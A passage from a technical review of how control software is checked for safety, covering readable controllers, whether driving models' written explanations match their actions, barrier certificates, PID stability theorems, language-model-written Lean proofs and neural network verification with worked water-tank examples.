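Controllers can rank differently on speed and size. Trees run quickly because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but a compact network can take fewer bytes than a large tree. The best compromise between readability and performance was a compact network for landing a simulated spacecraft and a tree for the video game Pong. A small controller performed well in both tasks, but none of the controllers solved Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs.

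Their paper prints a linear controller for a car in a valley whose engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill. With its variables renamed, it reads

```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*speed + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*speed - 0.630
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*speed + 0.054
```

and the car takes the action with the highest value. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, "left" is highest when the car is moving left faster than about 0.009. "Right" is highest at almost every other speed, up to a rightward speed of 0.067, which is close to the car's maximum of 0.07. The controller therefore mostly pushes the car in the direction in which it is already moving, which builds up the swing it needs to climb out. An engineer can work this out in a few minutes with a calculator, but running time and byte count give no indication of whether a reader will notice it.

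Kohler and colleagues defend their measurements by noting that the results agree with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations. But nobody read the 40,000 controllers, so the results are better evidence about how long formal checking takes than about what people can understand. The time that software needed to prove simple properties of neural networks rose steeply with both measurements, so compactness is useful even if no human reads the controller.

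### Explanations that driving models write

Some driving systems now produce an English explanation along with each planned manoeuvre. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a sentence such as "stop because the light is red" and outputs a path for the next few seconds. An assessor can rely on these sentences instead of examining the network only if the sentences are true, the car does what they describe, and the path depends on what they mean.

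Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, in simulations built from real drives. They judged 50 of them unreliable, and 43 of those referred to something that the images did not support. Only 16 of the 42 explanations for lane changes were reliable. Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path the model planned. The path was unsafe in 7 of those 26 cases, compared with 2 of the 74 where the explanation matched, so a mismatch is a useful warning. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates may differ in ordinary driving.

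*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models went left or right as they had written. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5 in 71 of 155, no better than chance. Some of Alpamayo's apparent failures may come from the measurement, which is based only on which side the path ends on. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. When Yu and colleagues built automatic checks for mismatches, adding the shape of the lane made them more accurate.

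Even a perfect match between the written reason and the path would not show that the reason influenced the path. To test for influence, Manalu and colleagues edited the models' explanations and left the images unchanged. Deleting AutoVLA's text changed its path more than reversing the text's meaning did. With Alpamayo 1.5, reversing the meaning moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a harmless rewording did, about a fifth of the effect of blanking out the cameras. AutoVLA's explanations described its driving better than Alpamayo 1.5's did, but their meaning had less effect on the driving.

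Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a more extreme case in ORION, another driving model. Its text agreed with its changes of speed in at least 74% of cases in every test scenario. But when they took an explanation that made the simulated car slow down and shuffled its words into nonsense, the car slowed by practically the same amount. Repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

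With Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, the meaning of the text affected the driving. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about braking for a car that was not there, the model drove 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. The researchers treat the 20 metres as an upper limit, because the simulator's images differed from the model's training data and this may have made it rely more on the text.

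A model's text can describe a manoeuvre without influencing it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, points out that some produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text. Training can also teach a model to rely on inputs other than the text. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that planning scores barely changed. The scores fell sharply when they removed the data on the car's own motion and route.

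Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples and found that further training often improved the path while the explanation stayed the same or got worse. They also prove that a model whose actions pass through its reasoning will always produce consistent explanations, but that a model can produce a consistent explanation and still compute its path in some other way. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, compared 13 models and found no correlation between the accuracy of their paths and that of their answers to questions about cause and effect in traffic.

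The explanations respond to the scene. When Manalu and colleagues digitally removed an object that a model had mentioned, the new explanation no longer mentioned it. An engineer investigating an incident could therefore use an explanation as a clue to what the model detected, but not as a record of why the car moved.

### The case for reading the controller itself

A readable program avoids this problem, but only if it is what runs on the machine. Every command then comes from the lines that the engineer reads. Of the 88 works on understandable policies that Saulières lists, 54 learn an understandable policy directly and 34 fit one to an existing policy. If a company reads the fitted program but installs the original network, it is again relying on a description that may be wrong.

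Reading the installed program helps with four kinds of safety work.

- **Debugging.** An engineer can trace a bad command to the number that caused it, such as the large derivative gain in the racing program, and changing that number changes the behaviour in a predictable direction.
- **Hazard analysis.** The text shows which sensors the controller uses. The racing program uses only two, so an analyst can ask of each one what the controller would do if the reading were stuck, late or wrong.
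- **Traceable requirements.** If a specification says that a valve must close above a certain pressure, an assessor can point to the line that closes it. A network's weights offer no such line.
- **Review of changes.** Two versions of a program can be compared line by line, and a reviewer can concentrate on the differences.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) shows how a review of changes could work. Ringer and Tokic's software repeatedly removes branches from a decision-tree controller, tests the smaller tree in simulation and records the change only if performance remains acceptable. On one spacecraft-landing task, it cut a tree from 1,024 end points to 32, and the average reward fell from 237 to 206. At the next recorded step, with 31 end points, the reward was 168. Part of this drop may be chance, because results varied widely between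 runs, but the drop is still a good reason to test even a one-line change. Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by counting end points, and they call for studies with users.

Professional reviewers can probably judge a controller better than the participants in the robot experiments did. Those participants had a few minutes per case, while engineers know the machine and can spend days on a controller, run simulations and proof software, and have colleagues check their work. Siu and colleagues concede that even formal methods experts rarely practise checking rules by hand, and suggest that people with auditing experience might do better. Neither robot experiment tested professional teams under these conditions, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

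### One rule on two tanks

A controller's safety also depends on the system it controls. Suppose a controller has to hold the water in a tank at a set level. At each step it adds enough water to raise the level by 1.2 times the error, or drains water if the error is negative. This is a proportional controller with a gain of 1.2, and its program is one line long.

If the measurement is up to date, an error e becomes

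e − 1.2 · e = −0.2 · e

so the error shrinks to a fifth at each step and changes sign. Now suppose that the sensor on a second tank reports the level one step late. The controller then corrects the previous error instead of the present one:

e(next) = e(now) − 1.2 · e(previous)

The table shows what happens in each tank if the level has been 10 centimetres too low for some time when the controller starts.

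| Step | Error without delay (cm) | Error with one-step delay (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −14.0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −11.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| 7 | 0.0 | −10.1 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −25.5 |

At step 1, the level in the second tank is already 2 centimetres too high, but the controller is still using the old reading, which showed it 10 centimetres too low, so it adds another 12 centimetres of water. Each later correction also relies on an old reading, so the swings grow.

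To find how fast they grow, look for solutions in which each error is z times the one before. Substituting this into the equation gives

z² − z + 1.2 = 0

The two solutions are complex numbers, so the error oscillates. Their product is 1.2 and they have equal size, so each has size √1.2, or about 1.095. The oscillation grows by about 9.5% a step and becomes ten times as large in about 25 steps, unless the tank overflows or runs dry first.

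The same calculation for other gains shows that the error dies away for any gain between 0 and 2 without the delay, but only between 0 and 1 with it. The same program with a gain of 1.2 is therefore safe on the tank without the delay and unsafe on the tank with it.

Changing the tank's shape can have the same effect. If the program gives its command in litres and engineers move the program to a tank with half the floor area, each litre raises the level twice as far. The effective gain becomes 2.4, and the error grows by 40% at each step even without a delay.

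### A hand-written rule that relied on one sensor

Engineers wrote the control law for the Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) by hand. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. False readings from one of these sensors triggered MCAS repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

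In their 2019 report on the first 737 MAX crash, Indonesia's transport safety investigators faulted MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS movement without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it, which would also set off several other warnings at the same time.

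A reader of the control law could have found the first weakness by noticing that MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. Readable controllers are useful in hazard analysis because they allow such discoveries, but someone has to ask what happens when a sensor reading is false. The second weakness was outside the control law, and Boeing needed tests with pilots in a realistic cockpit to find it.

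### What reading cannot supply

Explicit rules have the same limits when software checks them. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, reviewed about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour. They conclude that formal rules can provide strong guarantees, but only if the rules, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumptions about its motion are accurate. A controller's text leaves the following questions open:

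- **System dynamics.** A loaded lorry takes longer to stop than an empty one, and the braking program is the same for both.
- **Sensor error.** A line that compares a distance with 5 metres does not reveal whether the sensor is accurate to a centimetre or to a metre.
- **Timing.** The code does not show how old a reading is when it arrives, or how long the processor and the valve take to act on a command.
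- **Unlisted situations.** An "else" branch returns a command for everything that the conditions above it leave out, including situations that nobody considered. A reader can see that the branch exists, but not what will one day fall into it.
- **Failure rates.** The rate of dangerous failures depends on how often faults and difficult situations occur, and a reader cannot get that from the program.

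## Proving a fixed-form controller safe together with the system it controls

Most of the questions that a controller's text leaves open concern the system it controls. A closed-loop proof deals with them by stating the answers as assumptions and deriving safety from the assumptions and the controller together. It needs four things:

- a model of the controlled system, usually equations that give the next state from the present state and the command
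- the starting states, such as every water level within 10 centimetres of the target
- the unsafe states, such as every level more than 15 centimetres from the target
- bounds on disturbances, such as the most water that other users can draw in one step

The proof establishes that no run that begins in one of the specified starting states and obeys the model and the bounds ever reaches an unsafe state. It covers all such runs, for unlimited time if the method allows it, whereas a simulation tests only some of them.

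### Barrier certificates

Nobody can calculate infinitely many runs one by one. A barrier certificate makes this unnecessary. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. For a system that moves in steps, it must meet three conditions:

1. B is above zero at every unsafe state.
2. B is zero or below at every starting state.
3. B never increases from one step to the next.

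B starts at or below zero on every run and can never rise, so the system can never reach a state where B is positive. The states where B is zero or below form an invariant, a set that the closed loop cannot leave once inside. *BarrierBench* (2025), a set of problems for testing language models on finding such functions, credits the theorem to Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004).

The water tank without a delay is simple enough to check by hand. Its controller corrects 1.2 times the error at each step, which turns an error e into −0.2e. With the starting and unsafe states listed above, try B(e) = e² − 100:

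- At an unsafe state, e² is more than 225, so B is more than 125.
- At a starting state, e² is at most 100, so B is at most 0.
- In one step, B changes by 0.04e² − e² = −0.96e², which is never positive.

These three lines prove that the tank is safe from every permitted starting level, for ever.

Now suppose that other users add or draw up to 8 centimetres of water per step. Condition 3 fails, because a disturbance of 8 centimetres at zero error raises B from −100 to −36. But it is enough that whenever B is zero or below, it stays zero or below after the next step. If the error is at most 10 centimetres, the next error is at most 2 + 8 = 10 centimetres, so the proof still holds.

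With disturbances of up to 9 centimetres, the error can reach 11 and this certificate fails. The certificate e² − 144 still proves the tank safe, because an error of at most 12 leads to one of at most 2.4 + 9 = 11.4. A candidate certificate can fail because the system is unsafe or because the candidate is a poor choice. No certificate exists for the tank with a delayed sensor, because the run shown earlier reaches an error of 19.1 centimetres.

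### Searching for a program and its certificate together

For more complicated systems, software has to find the certificate, and it helps if the same software can also change the controller. Zhu, Magill and colleagues built such a tool in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). One of their examples is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright. The rod starts within 20 degrees of upright, with an angular velocity of at most 20 degrees per second in either direction. Its angle must stay below 90 degrees from upright and its angular velocity below 90 degrees per second.

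They first trained a neural network to balance the pendulum. They then supplied a sketch with two unknown gains, one for the angle and one for the angular velocity. The search starts with both gains at zero and repeatedly tries small random changes in opposite directions. It runs the resulting programs in simulation and moves the gains towards whichever imitates the network better, with a large penalty for unsafe states. It found

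```
command = -12.05*angle - 5.87*angular_velocity
```

This is a PID controller without the integral term. The command pushes against the lean and against the movement.

The user also supplies a template for the certificate, a polynomial in the angle and angular velocity of degree at most four with unknown coefficients. A solver looks for coefficients that satisfy the three conditions. To show that an expression is never negative, the solver tries to rewrite the expression as a sum of squares. It found suitable coefficients for this program.

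When the solver fails, the tool picks one starting state and halves the range of starting states around it until it finds a program and a certificate for the smaller range. It then looks for a starting state that the certificate does not cover, called the counterexample, and repeats the search around that state. The process ends when the certificates together cover all the starting states, but it is not guaranteed to end.

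Zhu and colleagues show the process on an oscillator with position x and velocity y. The first program was 0.39x − 1.41y, and its certificate left out the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. A second search, around that state, produced 0.88x − 2.34y. The finished controller is

```
if p1(x, y) <= 0 then 0.39*x - 1.41*y
else if p2(x, y) <= 0 then 0.88*x - 2.34*y
else abort
```

where p1 and p2 are the two certificates. At the counterexample, p1 is about 1,129 and p2 about −164, so the second branch takes over there.

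The proof makes this program harder to read. The commands remain short, but the conditions that choose between them are long polynomials. When Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's limit to 23 degrees, the tool needed three branches, each with a 13-term condition and coefficients as large as 115,496. An engineer can check the gains but must rely on the solver for the conditions.

### The proof covers the program and not the network

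Zhu and colleagues emphasise that a certificate for the program does not cover the network it imitates, because the network may act differently from the simpler program in some states. In their 23-degree test, the program was proven safe, but the pendulum became unsafe in 60 of 1,000 simulated runs when the network controlled it alone.

Zhu and colleagues therefore used the program and its certificate as a runtime guard. The guard uses the model to predict the state that each of the network's commands would produce. If that state is inside the invariant, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the guard replaces it with the program's command. They tested 15 systems, running each one 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, so each override count in the table is out of 5 million decisions. The table shows eight of the systems, and its last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settled.

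| System | Unsafe runs, network alone | Overrides | Extra computing time | Steps, guarded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Data-centre cooling | 0 | 0 | 4.7% | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum, 23 degrees | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart and pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
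| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The guard prevented every unsafe run. It never intervened in seven of the 15 systems. In the worst case, the oscillator, it replaced fewer than 2% of commands, though about a quarter of those overrides were unnecessary.

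The last column shows that the program without the network was slower in all 15 systems, by 3% for the motor and by a factor of 3.5 for the car. Many engineers would probably accept the small loss for the motor and install only the program, which needs no guard, but the choice is harder for the car.

These proofs also depend on an approximate model. Zhu and colleagues replaced terms such as sines with polynomials and treated the rate of change as constant during each step of 0.01 seconds. They note that this can be a poor approximation for strongly nonlinear systems. They set disturbance bounds by fitting a normal distribution to observations. A normal distribution has no largest value, so a real disturbance could exceed these bounds.

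### Training a program until the proof succeeds

The 2019 tool starts a new search when a proof fails. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, instead use the failed proof to correct the program. Their programs use if-then-else conditions to choose between linear formulas.

They use reachability analysis instead of a barrier certificate. For each short time interval, software computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop could be in, including the states between sensor readings, which the 2019 proofs leave out. The exact set usually has an awkward shape, so the software encloses it in a simpler, larger one. The excess accumulates from one interval to the next, so a safe controller can fail the check.

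Wang and Zhu measure how far the worst state in these sets violates the requirement. They change the program's parameters slightly in random directions, repeat the analysis, and move the parameters in the direction that reduces the violation. When the violation reaches zero, the analysis proves that the program meets the requirement. This procedure corrects real faults, but it also favours controllers whose behaviour is easy to enclose tightly.

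They completed the proof for all 14 test problems. Seven programs passed the check right after ordinary training. The other seven had performed well in simulation but failed the check, and they passed after 2 to 196 seconds of this correction. The correction is practical only because most checks take under 10 seconds.

Many of the proofs cover a small range of conditions. In one problem, an oscillator starts with its first variable between −0.51 and −0.49 and its second between 0.49 and 0.51. Most of them cover a limited time. Only three cover unlimited time, by showing that the system always returns to a region where the same argument applies again. None of the proofs includes sensor noise.

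### Insulin delivery and disturbances without a firm limit

Some disturbances have no useful upper bound. A person with type 1 diabetes may eat an unusually large meal, and no insulin controller can guarantee that blood sugar stays in range however large the meal is. A proof can then only bound the probability that blood sugar leaves the safe range.

In *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017), Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues searched for the three gains of a PID controller that doses insulin. Their model of the body has eight state variables. A day contains three meals of random size, averaging 40, 90 and 60 grams of carbohydrate, at random intervals of about five hours. The safety property is that blood glucose stays between 4 and 16 millimoles per litre. Healthy levels are between 4 and 10, but the property allows higher levels because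 short peaks after meals are unavoidable.

The software draws random meals and solves the equations modeling the body for each draw, with guaranteed error bounds, so rounding errors cannot cause it to classify an unsafe day as safe. Because the number of draws is finite, the result is an interval that contains the true probability with 99% confidence.

The best PID controller was proved to leave the safe glucose range with a probability between 0.196 and 0.246, or on roughly one day in five. With only a constant background dose of insulin, the probability was at least 0.973. In 1,000 simulated days, glucose never fell below 4, which would have been the more dangerous failure, and the four controllers designed in the study spent at most 0.45% of the time out of range.

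They also calculated how large the first meal could be without any risk of leaving the range in the next 12 hours. This calculation covers every meal size up to the limit and uses no random draws. The limit was about 88 grams with the PID controller and 69 grams without it. The average second meal was 90 grams, which explains why the best controller failed so often.

The 2017 model gave the controller continuous, exact glucose readings. Two years later, most of the same researchers called this unrealistic for most embedded systems in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019). They instead modelled a sensor that takes a noisy reading every five minutes from the fluid under the skin, where glucose levels lag behind those in the blood. They also required glucose to be close to its target at the end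 of the day, and aimed for a 95% probability of meeting both requirements.

The proof did not confirm that any insulin controller reached that target. The interval for the best one was 0.942 to 0.992, so its true probability could be above or below 95%. Even the upper end would mean a breach on about one day in 130. These results are not comparable with the much worse figures from 2017, because the largest meal now averaged 70 grams instead of 90.

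The same method did confirm that a PID controller for a car engine's fuel supply met its target, a 96% probability of keeping the air-fuel mixture within set limits. The interval for that probability was 96.3% to 100%.

### Stability when the model is uncertain

All of these proofs start from a specific set of equations for the controlled system. For PID controllers, mathematicians can sometimes prove stability for every system that satisfies a few bounds, without knowing its equations.

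Zhao, Zhu and Guo (2026), in *Necessary and Sufficient Criteria for Global PID Regulation of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*, consider machines in which the command affects the acceleration, such as a motor that positions an arm. They assume three bounds. L₁ limits how strongly a displacement can push the machine further away, as gravity does to a leaning pendulum. L₂ limits how strongly speed can reinforce itself. The third bound is a minimum effect of the command, which they set to 1 by choosing the units. They prove that a PID controller brings every such machine to any constant target, from any starting state, exactly when

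- Ki > 0
- Kp > L₁
- (Kp − L₁) · (Kd − L₂) > Ki

For example, let L₁ = 2, L₂ = 1, Kp = 5 and Kd = 4. Then (Kp − L₁)(Kd − L₂) = 3 × 3 = 9, so any integral gain above 0 and below 9 works for all of these machines. At a gain of 10, at least one of them fails to settle.

These conditions come from the machine that reaches all three bounds at once, whose acceleration is L₁ · position + L₂ · velocity + command. Its error settles if every solution of

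λ³ + (Kd − L₂) · λ² + (Kp − L₁) · λ + Ki = 0

has a negative real part, and the Routh–Hurwitz test turns that requirement into the three inequalities. The surprising part of the theorem is that passing this one linear test is enough for all the nonlinear machines as well. In general, a nonlinear system with three state variables can pass the linear test at every point and still not settle, so Zhao and colleagues needed a new proof for this class.

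For machines with several coupled movements, the same three conditions apply if the movements in each pair affect each other symmetrically. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the effects can be asymmetric without limit, no fixed gains work for every machine. An earlier paper, *Necessary and Sufficient PID Gain Regions for Global Stabilization* (2025), left some gains for coupled systems neither proven to work nor ruled out. *Theory and Design of Extended PID Control for Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves stability for an extended form of PID control under random disturbances.

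A learning algorithm can use such a result by searching only among gains proved stable. *Towards Guaranteed Optimal PID Tuning for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Zhu, Zhao and Guo, 2026) does this with an algorithm that receives only a performance score for each set of gains. In one simulation, again with L₁ = 2 and L₂ = 1, it chose Kp = 2.4056, Ki = 1.1097 and Kd = 3.7384. The product in the third condition is 1.1107, only 0.001 more than Ki, which is the smallest margin the search allowed. The algorithm moved to the edge of the safe region because gains there scored better over the five seconds measured. If the true value of L₁ were 2.01, the product would be 1.083 and the guarantee would no longer apply. A designer who is unsure of the bounds should require a larger margin.

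Stability is also weaker than safety, because a stable machine eventually reaches its target but may overshoot into an unsafe state on the way. Zhao and colleagues' theorem puts no limit on the overshoot. They also show that some of the machines it covers have no exponential rate of settling that holds from every starting state.

### Proofs that language models write

Finding a certificate takes ingenuity, but checking one is routine. Language models therefore suit the task, since their suggestions need not be trustworthy if independent software checks them. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a certificate and, where needed, a controller. Automatic solvers then try to prove each condition. If the solvers fail, a language model writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and Lean's small core program checks every step. The model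 cannot change the statement it has to prove.

In one of their examples, the system has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and two commands that must stay between −1 and 1. It starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the commands

u₁ = −x₁ / (1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂ / (1 + x₂²)

and the certificate x₁² + x₂² − 1, written here with the sign used above. The certificate is negative inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and positive outside it. The starting states lie inside. The nearest unsafe state is about 1.83 from the origin, so the unsafe states lie outside. The commands never exceed 0.5 in size.

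To show that the system cannot cross the circle, software still has to prove that the certificate is falling at every point on it. Two of the four solvers could not handle the cosine in the equations, a third required limits on the variables that the problem did not have, and the fourth ran out of time. The language model then wrote a Lean proof that the certificate falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. Lean rejected the first two attempts for technical errors and accepted the third.

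Cao and colleagues' system proved 81 of 105 problems in this way. For 22 of the 81, solvers alone could not verify the same certificate. Lean proofs are also exact, whereas many solvers round numbers. Earlier studies often simplified the problem to suit the solvers, for instance by leaving out a small region around the target.

*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) begins a shared library of definitions and theorems for machine-checked proofs about control systems. Software can recheck such proofs automatically whenever the system changes, which would help with controllers that engineers retrain.

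An assessor has to read the theorem's assumptions and decide whether the equations, starting states and unsafe states describe the real machine, because Lean cannot check this. The assessor does not have to trust the language model or follow the proof.

### What the fixed form contributes and what can void the proof

A fixed-form controller is much easier to prove safe because it is small and has a simple mathematical structure; its readability does not help the solver. In the 23-degree pendulum test, the network has about 48,700 weights, while the program that replaced it calculates its commands from six gains. Combining a linear controller with a polynomial model of the system gives a polynomial closed loop, which solvers can handle. For a plain PID controller, the proof can reduce to three inequalities that an engineer can check on paper.

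A correct proof can fail to apply to the machine, probably most often because the model is wrong. When Zhu and colleagues made their simulated pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, they had to find a new program and a new certificate, which took 581 seconds. On a real machine, someone would have to notice the change in weight before starting that search.

A proof that assumes continuous control can also fail when the controller samples its input. Suppose a controller continuously corrects a tank's level at a rate, per minute, of three times the error. The error decays smoothly, as it would with any positive gain. If the same controller reads the level once a minute and holds its command between readings, it corrects by three times the error before the next reading. An error of e becomes −2e, so the error changes sign and doubles in size every minute.

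Saturation occurs when a motor or valve reaches its limit and a larger command has no further effect. Zhao and colleagues' theorem assumes that every increase in the command has at least a minimum effect, but no real motor satisfies this for arbitrarily large commands. For example, suppose a machine's acceleration is 2 · position + command, and its motor can supply at most 10. At position 6, the outward push is 12, so the machine accelerates away whatever gains the controller has. Cao and colleagues' example avoids this problem because the conditions to prove include the limits on the commands.

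A program that switches between PID controllers can be unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose a system has two errors, a and b. Controller 1 turns them into (2b, 0), and controller 2 turns them into (0, 2a). Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if a program alternates between them, starting with controller 1, the errors grow from (0, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on, so a separate stability proof for each branch is not enough. The racing car's acceleration program is less exposed to this risk because its two branches have the same gains and differ only in their target.

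In Zhu and colleagues' programs, each branch has its own invariant as its condition, so an active branch cannot drive the system out of the region that its certificate covers. Wang and Zhu replace the abrupt switch with a smooth blend of the two branches and prove the blend safe. If an engineer installs the printed if-then program instead, the proof does not cover it, and its commands can differ noticeably from the blend's. For one of their oscillator programs, before the correction, the if-then rule gives a command of 0.35 at the origin, while the blend gives 0.48.

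## Proofs for neural network controllers

Software can prove properties of a neural network controller even when people cannot interpret its weights. The proof needs an exact formula for the controller, and a trained network is one. Proofs are difficult because even a small network can have thousands of weights, so verification software computes bounds that certainly contain the true answer but may be much too wide.

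Some proofs cover only the network and show that its output stays within given limits for every input in a given range. Others cover the closed loop and show that the network and the system it controls together stay out of the unsafe states.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The classic test case for proofs about a network alone is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, takes five inputs describing the two aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. A property to prove might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

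*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first attempts to prove ten such properties took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The competition now includes 186 of these problems and allows 116 seconds for each.

A correct advisory does not guarantee a safe flight, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft moves and what the pilot does. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares software for closed-loop proofs. One of its test problems is a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend, using nine networks with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another aircraft and is descending towards it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second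 steps.

At a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, two tools proved this even for a pilot who always chooses the worst acceleration the advisory permits. At 22.5 feet per second, the proof succeeded for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, but the aircraft came too close with the worst choice. At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, it came too close with either choice. A hand calculation suggests that the networks did not cause these last two failures. Starting from 129 feet with a descent rate of 25.5 feet per second, even the strongest permitted climb from the first second leaves a separation of only 99.5 feet after two seconds, so no advisory could have met the requirement.

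### Passing bounds through two neurons

Suppose that a network with two neurons controls the level in a tank. Both are ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If e is the error in the level, the neurons and the correction u are

- n₁ = ReLU(e)
- n₂ = ReLU(−e)
- u = 1.2 · n₁ − 1.2 · n₂

When the error is positive, n₁ equals e and n₂ is zero, and when it is negative, n₁ is zero and n₂ equals −e. In both cases u = 1.2e, so this network is the earlier water-tank controller in another form. Without a sensor delay, it turns an error between −10 and 10 centimetres into one between −2 and 2.

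The simplest verification method passes a range of values through each operation in turn:

1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 10.
2. The correction u lies between −12 and 12.
3. The next error, e − u, lies between −22 and 22.

The range for u is exact, but the last step treats u and e as independent. It allows for an error of −10 together with a correction of 12, although that correction occurs only when the error is 10. If levels more than 15 centimetres from the target are unsafe, this method fails to prove the tank safe, even though it is.

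Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain a better method, which encloses each neuron between two straight lines. For an input x between −10 and 10, ReLU(x) is never below 0.5x and never above 0.5x + 5. Applying this to both neurons gives

- 0.5e ≤ n₁ ≤ 0.5e + 5
- −0.5e ≤ n₂ ≤ −0.5e + 5
- 1.2e − 6 ≤ u ≤ 1.2e + 6
- −0.2e − 6 ≤ e − u ≤ −0.2e + 6

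The next error therefore lies between −8 and 8. This range is four times too wide, but it is narrow enough to prove the step safe.

Splitting the starting range removes the remaining excess. For errors between 0 and 10, n₁ is exactly e and n₂ is exactly 0, so the next error lies between −2 and 0. For the other half of the range, the next error lies between 0 and 2. Li and colleagues' tool, α,β-CROWN, splits ranges wherever its bounds are inconclusive, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each of 12 variables produces 4,096 pieces.

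### Following the closed loop over time

Reachability analysis repeats this calculation, using the range after one step as the starting range for the next. For the tank, without splitting, the largest possible error in centimetres changes as follows.

| Step | True value | Simple ranges | Straight-line bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 22 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 48.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 106.5 | 5.1 |

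With simple ranges, the excess from each step feeds into the next, so a loop that settles quickly appears to be unstable.

Enclosing sets of states in boxes adds another error. For example, a system with two state variables might rotate every state by 45 degrees around the target at each step. The smallest upright square that contains a square turned by 45 degrees is 1.41 times as wide, so the computed box grows by that factor at each step. After eight steps, every state is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide. Verification tools use more flexible shapes than boxes, but some excess usually remains.

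In 2026, four tools attempted Sasaki and colleagues' 12 problems. The table gives computing times for successful proofs by three of them. In the third column, 3 × 64 means three hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

| Problem | State variables | Network | Time horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle robot | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
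| Quadcopter | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | no proof | no result listed | no proof |

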